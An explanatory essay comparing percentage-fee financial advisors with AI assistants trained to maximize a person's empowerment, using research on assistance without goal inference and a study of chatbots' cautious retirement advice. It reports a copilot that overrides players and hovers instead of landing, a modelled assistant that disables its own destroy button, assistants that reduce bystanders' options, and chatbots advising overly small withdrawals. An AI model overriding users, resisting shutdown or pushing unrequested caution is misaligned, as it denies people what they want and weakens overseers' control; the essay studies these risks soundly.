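An advisor can ask a retiree what her money is for, but some AI researchers have tried to build assistants that help people without knowing their goals. Such an assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment, which depends on how much she could still do. Like an advisor's percentage fee, empowerment usually falls when a retiree spends her savings, and it doesn't rise when she enjoys what she bought.

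### Helping without knowing the goal

Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the future state of the world. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), write it as:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here s is the person's present situation, A is a series of actions, and S is the situation after a set number of steps, called the horizon. I is mutual information, which measures how much better we could predict S if we knew A. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. Mutual information is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

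I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

H(S | s) is our uncertainty about the outcome before we know what she did, and H(S | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. In a deterministic world her actions settle the outcome, so none remains. Our initial uncertainty is greatest when all N outcomes within her reach are equally likely, and her empowerment is then log₂ N bits. That is 3 bits for eight outcomes and 4 bits for sixteen. Outcomes that depend only on luck add nothing, so someone watching a roulette wheel has no empowerment over where the ball lands.

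Researchers like this measure because the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. Many earlier assistants inferred a person's goal from her behavior, which goes wrong if the designers left her real goal off the list. Du and colleagues tested both approaches on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the assistant could move them. These are the results when she started in the center:

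| What the assistant did | How often she reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Maximized her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the person wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue about her goal. An advisor who wrongly assumes that a client is saving for her children can likewise fail to discover his mistake, because a client who goes along with his plan looks just like one who agrees with it. An assistant that maximized empowerment avoided this mistake, but the person took nearly twice as long to reach her goal as she did with an assistant that had the right goal on its list.

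In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to larger problems, including a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that maximizing their version of empowerment can raise a lower bound on the average reward people receive across the goals they might have. The proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all possible states, that a person can eventually reach any state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead.

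These assumptions fit a maze better than retirement savings. A retiree has a few definite plans and limited time, and she can't recover money she spends on a trip. A minimum average outcome also allows some people to do badly, most likely those whose goals use up their options.

### A retiree with four trips to choose from

Suppose a retiree can choose from four trips: a cruise, a week in Rome, a walking holiday and a visit to her sister. Each costs one unit of money, and she can repeat any of them. She has four units and plenty of time. An outcome is a tally of the trips she takes, such as two cruises and one visit to her sister, with one unit unspent.

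With n units, the number of possible tallies is:

N = (n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1) / 24

With four units, she can reach 70 tallies, which is 6.13 bits of empowerment. If she spends one unit on going to Rome, she can reach 35 tallies with the remaining three, or 5.13 bits. The trip lowers her empowerment by exactly one bit, and the formula does not include whether she enjoyed it.

The result changes if only two more trips fit within the horizon. She can then reach 15 tallies whether she has four units or three. Going to Rome doesn't reduce her empowerment in this case, because she couldn't have used the fourth unit.

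The one-bit loss is small, but an assistant may add up her empowerment year after year. Suppose it does this for ten years without discounting, and each year measures her empowerment over a period long enough for her to spend everything she has. If she takes one trip a year until her money runs out, her yearly scores are 6.13, 5.13, 3.91 and 2.32 bits, then zero, for a total of 17.5. The total is highest, at 61.3 bits, if she stays home for all ten years.

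Getting older doesn't necessarily correct this. Suppose she will be too frail for the walking holiday after 75. If she keeps all four units until then, she can still reach 35 tallies of the other three trips. If she goes walking at 74, she can reach only 20. So at 76 the assistant scores her higher for having stayed home, although she has missed the walking holiday for good.

However, empowerment can favor spending. For example, she might need a knee operation, also costing one unit, before she can go anywhere except to her sister's. An assistant that looks only two purchases ahead would count eight outcomes she can reach before the operation and 15 after it. If it maximized her empowerment, it would encourage her to have the operation. By contrast, an advisor who charges a percentage of her assets loses the same fee whether she spends the money on the operation or on a trip to Rome.

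### Hovering instead of landing

Researchers have seen an assistant go wrong in much this way. Du and colleagues recruited 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot program could override the player's controls but didn't know where the site was. The researchers trained it with this reward:

Reward = reward for the task + c × empowerment

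The number c sets how much empowerment counts. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so the researchers instead measured how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten short random flights.

With c at 0.001, players landed successfully 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when the copilot's reward left out empowerment. The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. But when c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing a landing.

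Landing is the purpose of the flight, just as spending is a large part of the purpose of saving, and both use up options. A hovering copilot therefore closely resembles an advisor who always finds a reason to wait. The experiment also shows that the same objective can help at one weight and harm at another. Retirement may be harder to get right, because a player can tell at once that the craft isn't landing, while a retiree may take years to notice that she isn't spending.

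Myers and colleagues also warn that maximizing empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits her ability to pursue others. In their example, a couple who have a child can go to far fewer places on vacation, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children. This example is harder to dismiss than the hovering spacecraft, because no adjustment to the controls would give parents more places to go.

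Their own measure, effective empowerment, differs from the one in the trips example because it uses the choices a person tends to make instead of the most informative choices she could make. If a retiree spends nothing whatever happens, her choices carry no information about the future and her effective empowerment is zero, even with $1,000,000 in the bank. So this measure doesn't reward a balance she will never touch.

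But a woman who goes to Rome every spring and would never consider going anywhere else also scores zero because her choices are completely predictable, even though she may be perfectly happy. A woman whose choices are hard to predict will also score zero once she runs out of money, so the assistant has a reason to make her savings last.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring a person's power by the goals she can attain. For each goal she might have, they define a capability C:

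C = 1 if she has attained the goal; otherwise C = γ × the expected value of C at the next step

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a goal she could reach soon counts for more than a distant one. They then add up C² over all possible goals and take the logarithm:

Power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + …)

The exponent can be any number above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power, much as with ordinary empowerment. The important change is that a goal she has already attained counts in full.

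To see what difference this makes, give the retiree five possible goals: keeping her home, which she already has, and having been on each of the four trips. Set γ at 0.95 and let each trip take one step. Here is how her power changes if she takes a different trip each time:

| Her situation | Power |
|---|---|
| Four units, no trips taken | 2.20 bits |
| Three units, one trip taken | 2.23 bits |
| No money left, all four trips taken | 2.32 bits |

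Her power rises as she spends, and is highest when she has done everything on the list and has no money left. If she starts with only one unit, her power is again 2.20 bits beforehand, since she could choose any trip, but it falls to 1 bit afterward because she can't afford the other three. The measure still falls when she loses real alternatives, but it no longer falls with every trip.

This result depends on how the goals are described. If the goal were "being in Rome" rather than "having been to Rome", the trip would stop counting once she came home. If each of the 70 exact tallies is a separate goal, going to Rome lowers the score by about 0.9 bits, and the original problem returns. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that results can be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to make every possible state a goal, but that is what brings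 the problem back in the trips example.

They also show that their assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. In one example, where a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and γ is 0.99, the best policy is to ask once and then obey. That would be a reasonable way to treat a retiree who wants to spend $50,000 on a kitchen and a trip. She gets a chance to catch a mistake, but the assistant can't keep asking her to wait, because a goal it never lets her reach adds nothing to her power.

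These results come from toy models, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests in realistic settings to later work. They asked whether an assistant could be both safe and useful without knowing anything about people's actual goals, but they also describe a compromise in which it learns about those goals and gives the likelier ones more weight. Du and colleagues likewise suggest combining goal inference with preserving options, since goal inference works best when the list of goals is short and correct. For retirement advice, the compromise looks much better than ignoring the retiree's goals, because the assistant could simply ask her what she wants.

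### Comparing the advisor and the assistant

An advisor who charges a percentage fee and an assistant that maximizes ordinary empowerment have a good deal in common, but the differences matter too:

| | Advisor with a percentage fee | Assistant maximizing empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure counts | Savings he manages | Outcomes she could still reach |
| Credit for a trip she enjoyed | None | None |
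| Role of the measure | His income | The objective of its training |
| Effect of more savings | The fee keeps rising at the same rate | Empowerment rises more slowly and can level off |
| Effect of spending that opens up options | The fee falls | Empowerment can rise |
| Legal duties to her | Loyalty and care | Unsettled |

The shared weakness is hard to spot because each cautious suggestion looks prudent. Suppose a financial adviser or an AI assistant tells a retiree to wait a year before taking a trip. She might have a medical test coming up, or the market might have just fallen, and there could be another good reason the next year. She could end up never going without getting bad advice in any single conversation.

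This bias should be easier to detect in an assistant than in a human advisor, whose career can't be rerun with a different fee. Developers can give copies of the same assistant the same imaginary client, vary the weight each copy gives to empowerment, and see whether the advice about spending changes.

The biggest difference is that an advisor cares about other things besides his fee. He might readily give up $500 a year because he likes his client and wants her to have a nice kitchen. An assistant trained only to maximize empowerment has nothing to weigh against even a small loss of options unless its designers add something, so in this respect it could be more biased than any advisor. But designers can change an objective directly, as Du and colleagues did when they adjusted c, while a regulator who wants to change how advisors are paid has to deal with a whole industry.

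Empowerment is less dangerous than the fee in one respect, which is that it grows more slowly with wealth. In the trips example, with plenty of time, taking one trip lowers empowerment by log₂((n + 4)/n), which is 2.32 bits for someone with one unit, 1 bit with four units, and 0.26 bits with 20. If a unit is $50,000, the woman with $1,000,000 has 20 units, and spending one lowers her empowerment by 2 percent and her advisor's fee by 5 percent. So the objective penalizes spending least for wealthy people, who are the most likely to be spending too little, and it doesn't penalize spending at all once the woman has more than she could use in the time available.

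That helps only if the assistant avoids small losses less consistently than large ones. A strict maximizer avoids a loss of 0.26 bits as reliably as a loss of 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham instead have their assistant choose at random, with the odds favoring higher scores. If we apply a mild version of their rule to the trips, a difference of 1 bit makes the assistant twice as likely to favor staying home as going, while a difference of 0.26 bits makes it only 1.2 times as likely. The planning horizon also matters, because an assistant that plans 30 years ahead for a woman of 88 will find uses for money that she will never be able to spend.

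Gifts raise a similar problem for both helpers. If the retiree gives her daughter $50,000, the advisor loses part of his fee and the assistant records a loss of options, even though the daughter gains some. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to people whose options the assistant doesn't count, by simulating a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids. Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do.

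Assistants that inferred the user's goal were no safer for bystanders, reducing their empowerment in 49 to 96 percent of layouts. When Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, the harm largely disappeared, but the user achieved less. An assistant that counted the daughter's options would be fairer about the gift, though somebody would have to decide how to weigh them against her mother's.

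A client can also dismiss her advisor, and he can't stop her. People can usually stop using an AI assistant too, but the objective of preserving their options could give a capable assistant a reason to resist. Heitzig and Potham modeled an assistant with a pause button and a button that destroys it. Under most of the conditions they considered, the assistant kept the pause button working but disabled the destroy button. It disabled that button because losing its help for good would reduce the person's power, not because it had an income to protect, as an advisor does.

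An investment adviser who neglects a client's goals may be breaking the law, but it is less clear who would be responsible if a general-purpose chatbot did the same.

### When options are worth keeping

Someone could object that a retiree is right to keep her options open, because she doesn't know how long she will live or whether she will need expensive care, and she may change her mind about what she wants. If an assistant knows even less than she does, preserving her options seems like a sensible default.

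This is a good argument for keeping a reserve, but it doesn't justify counting options. Suppose that a unit of money is worth 1 to her if she spends it on a trip now. If she keeps it and turns out to need care, it will be worth 5. If she doesn't need care, she will take the trip later but enjoy it only 70 percent as much. With a 10 percent chance of needing the money for care, the value of keeping it is:

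0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 0.7 = 1.13

She should wait. But if she already has a large reserve, there may be only a 2 percent chance that she will need this particular unit. The value of keeping it is then:

0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.79

Now she should go. Whether she should go changes when the chance passes about 7 percent, but the trip reduces the number of possible tallies by the same amount either way. Counting tallies also gives four cruises the same weight as four visits to her sister, even if she gets seasick.

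Waiting is also more valuable when she expects to learn something. If she has a scan next month, it makes sense to keep the $50,000 until she gets the result. If the result is good, she has less reason to keep the money, but she could still take the same number of trips, so an assistant that only counts trips would give her the same advice before and after the scan.

Preserving options is therefore most defensible when an assistant has little information and the decision is hard to reverse. If a user has told a chatbot only that she is about to hand over her life savings, it should probably slow her down. There is much less justification for doing so after she has explained her health, her income and what she wants to leave her children.

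### What chatbots advise retirees to withdraw

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested what would happen if people followed a chatbot's advice for life. The researchers asked American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing, and used the answers of 952 people, 132 of them retired. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Every year, each simulated person sent OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a request written by a survey respondent in a similar position, with the figures changed to match. A smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed them exactly.

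More than 98 percent of the retirement withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4 percent of savings or less. In the researchers' life-cycle model, almost nobody withdrew less than 4 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra relied on similar rules of thumb.

When GPT-5.2 mentioned the 4 percent rule, the researchers took it to mean spending 4 percent of the current balance each year, which is very cautious over a long retirement. Suppose the woman with $1,000,000 follows this rule, earns the benchmark's 4 percent after inflation, and pays no advisor's fee. She spends about $40,000 a year and still has about $953,000 after 30 years. She could have spent $55,600 a year and used up her savings over the same period.

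The advice was cautious at younger ages too. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting their spending by about as much even when they had plenty of savings. If people followed that advice, there would be little point in saving for emergencies. In the life-cycle model, people drew on their savings instead, so their spending barely fell.

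Part of the 98 percent figure comes from the researchers' coding, which recorded no withdrawal when a reply named no amount to spend or save, even though the chatbot might not have objected to one. But when they had GPT-5.2 give the amounts directly, 92.4 percent of withdrawals were still 4 percent or less, so the coding explains only a little. The comparison with the life-cycle model is a more serious problem, because the model leaves out medical bills and bequests, two of the best reasons for real retirees to withdraw slowly. The study shows that GPT-5.2 is more cautious than this model, but it can't show how much of that caution is a mistake.

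The wording of the request also mattered. The researchers wrote a more detailed prompt that gave the person's full finances, asked for advice in her best interest and stated that she didn't care about wealth after death. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended larger withdrawals, and people spent down more of their savings in retirement. The prompt changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the statement about wealth after death. But the result suggests that some of the model's caution came from not knowing what the money was for.

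This is evidence of something like accumulation bias, but not of what causes it. ChatGPT doesn't charge a percentage of its users' savings, and nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI or Google trained these models to maximize empowerment. The models may have picked up the 4 percent rule from the many people who recommend it. If so, a human advisor who recommends 4 percent could be repeating the same convention, and we can infer little from his advice alone about the influence of his fee. Advisors who charge percentage fees presumably wrote some of the models' training text, so those fees might have helped shape the convention, but the study didn't look into this.

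Chatbots also don't always discourage spending. One 25-year-old in the survey wanted to go out more and admitted to a "struggle to justify spending". GPT-5.2 suggested automatically moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account labeled "FUN", and described spending that money as "a goal, not a failure". The researchers still recorded its recommended saving rate as about 29 percent of take-home pay. A retiree who asks for help enjoying her money may get similar encouragement, while one who asks only how to make it last is more likely to hear about the 4 percent rule.
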